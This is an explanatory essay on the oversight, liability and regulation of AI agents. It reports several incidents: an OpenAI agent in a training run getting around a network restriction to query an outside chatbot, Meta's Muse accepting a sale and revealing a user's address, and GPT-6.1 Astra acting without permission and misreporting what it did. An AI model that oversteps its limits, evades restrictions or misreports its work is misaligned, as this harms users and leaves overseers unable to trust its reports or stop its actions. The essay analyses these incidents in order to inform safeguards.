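In Anthropic's 2026 data on Claude Code, experienced users let the agent act without individual approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. Many of them had apparently moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. This can be a sensible use of attention, but it protects only against mistakes that someone notices in time.

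An agent with blanket permission can act without asking its user to approve each action. Meta's personal agent Muse, released in September 2026, can send emails, sell a car and book travel for its user, according to TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026). That month, it accepted a $600 offer for technology reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. The news outlet Mint reports that Robb had set the permission to "Always" but expected Muse to check with him about offers. Meta said that Muse hadn't breached its privacy controls, and promised a clearer prompt.

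Robb had given permission, but the software applied it differently from how he understood it. Choosing "Always" once let the agent negotiate with buyers, accept a price and reveal where he could be found, although these carry quite different risks. A narrower permission might let the agent accept offers above $550 for that keyboard until Sunday, and require approval before it gives anyone an address. Meta keeps an audit trail of Muse's actions, but that can't undo the disclosure of an address.

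Review can also come too late when monitoring works. Ynet's Hebrew-language report *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* describes a training run on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent was trying to identify a person from biographical clues. Its search tool didn't provide the answer, so the agent got around a network restriction and put questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and amid confusion over whether to end the experiment, staff took another two and a half hours to stop it by hand.

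The office should therefore decide in advance which alerts end a run and who can end it, and practise ending runs. Without a quick stop, one error can lead to many. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent may make a wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

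OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 to do harder tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. On 28 September it said that it had shelved the release (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without getting permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Astra was a different model from the one in the training run of 20 September.

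GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in one respect: it was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Training that rewards persistence at every obstacle could explain both changes, since it would make the model less likely to give up when it hits a fault but more likely to push past a refusal. OpenAI hasn't identified the cause of the regression and plans to investigate it, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

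The inaccurate reports matter as much as the overstepping, because a supervisor who relies on them can't tell that anything went wrong. Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that oversight should use records the agent can't alter. For the timetable agent, the harness's log of visited pages would be enough.

The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release over scope and honesty. The news reports give no failure rates or pass mark, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or whether earlier models would have passed.

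### Who answers for an agent's acts

An AI system isn't a legal person, and criminal liability often depends on knowledge or intent, so a court can't simply treat the agent as the offender. Responsibility may fall on the model's developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, or the person who uses it. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can escape responsibility by saying its AI acted on its own.

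Organisations that deploy agents have the clearest duties. Four British regulators have said that deployers remain responsible for using agents within existing law, according to Poultney's *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (2026). Under laws such as the EU AI Act, the developer may have to test and document the system, while the deployer decides how to use it and must follow the developer's instructions. Mayer Brown advises companies to state in their contracts who has which duty and who pays for the agent's acts. The position of developers is less settled, and in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), Rossini sees essential gaps in liability, especially for them.

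In August 2026 a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops for its users. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held on the evidence before it that, under the federal computer fraud law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling helps people who want to shop through an agent, but it also suggests they may be responsible when something goes wrong. It doesn't settle what happens when an agent does something its user never asked for.

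Some banks' contracts place the losses that agents cause on customers, who usually can't inspect the model or its training. Under Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026, customers use agents at their own risk, and every transaction that an agent starts counts as authorised. JPMorgan Chase will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own from 1 January 2027. A customer who hands over a password is very unlikely to recover money that the agent loses, according to Journal de l'économie's *Des bots d'IA entrent dans les comptes bancaires des utilisateurs sans invitation*. Banks also struggle to tell an authorised agent from one that has gone beyond its instructions, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

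Under the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, presented on 11 November 2026, a consumer first using an agent that can make contracts would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none. The consumer could change this choice at any time. If the agent's provider receives money for proposing a contract, the agent would need the consumer's confirmation regardless of this choice.

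Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would not apply until a year after they enter into force. This provision does not cover financial services. The middle option would encourage narrower permissions than "Always", but a consumer could still misunderstand a choice, as Robb did.

Authorities are also acting under existing powers. By 24 November, Meta had changed Muse's consumer terms after talks with Britain's competition regulator and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the data protection regulator. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

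### The arguments about wider freedom

OpenAI favours staged deployment, in which it widens access gradually and monitors what happens. The argument for this assumes that some failures appear only when an agent works for a long time in realistic conditions. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports that assumption, but many realistic conditions can be simulated. The company has moved the training of its most advanced models from the live internet to saved web pages until its safeguards allow more access.

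Staged deployment also assumes that monitoring catches failures before they do serious harm. Monitoring did so in several cases, but OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach and hours to stop the run on 20 September. Finally, staged deployment assumes that the developer will hold back when the evidence is bad, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and in its earlier pause. Critics can reply that the company sets its own standard while outsiders carry part of the risk. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, though these organisations hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

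Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control. This is generally true of a given agent, since a person who can't intervene loses a chance to correct it. But Feng and colleagues point out that people can make results worse when the information is too complex for them to follow, and that a fully autonomous agent in a closed simulation can't affect the outside world.

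Mitchell and colleagues also see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify these risks. This is convincing for the travel office, which loses almost nothing by keeping the power to interrupt the agent. It may be less convincing where an agent has to act faster than anyone could intervene. Their conclusion also leaves most practical decisions open, because *Defining AI Agents* notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so builders mostly have to choose among lower levels of autonomy.

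Marcus wants to go further with agents already on sale. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (10 October 2026), he infers from repeated incidents at OpenAI and a new one at Anthropic that nobody can trust the current generation of agents. Much of the published evidence comes from tests and training, often with weaker safeguards than products have. It is therefore only indirect evidence of how dangerous the products are, though it does show what the underlying models may do when a safeguard fails.

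Marcus then compares agents to cars with defective brakes, which manufacturers must take off the road until they are fixed. The comparison is fair in that a recall doesn't require proof that every car will crash. It is less helpful for deciding when the recall should end, because engineers can test a repaired brake, but there is no agreed test for when an agent has become trustworthy. A recall of agents could therefore last indefinitely. Marcus could answer that the lack of a test is a reason not to sell the product. His demand covers only open-ended agents with internet access, so it might leave room for an agent with a narrow task and fixed permissions.

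Opponents of broad restrictions point to what users would lose. Tom's Guide's AI editor, who uses agents regularly, notes that they can save someone an hour on a task, and advises readers to limit agents' permissions instead of giving them up. Bank customers could also miss out on interest. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move savings from accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this would cost banks $47 billion a year, which gives them a commercial reason to block agents as well as a security reason.

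But an agent doesn't always need the widest permission to be useful. A banking agent could read the balances, find a better account and leave the transfer to the customer, who would still earn nearly all the extra interest. Similarly, the timetable agent could draft an email to an operator whose timetable is missing, for a clerk to send. Letting the agent send these emails itself would save perhaps a minute per message, which is too little to justify letting it write to strangers in the office's name.
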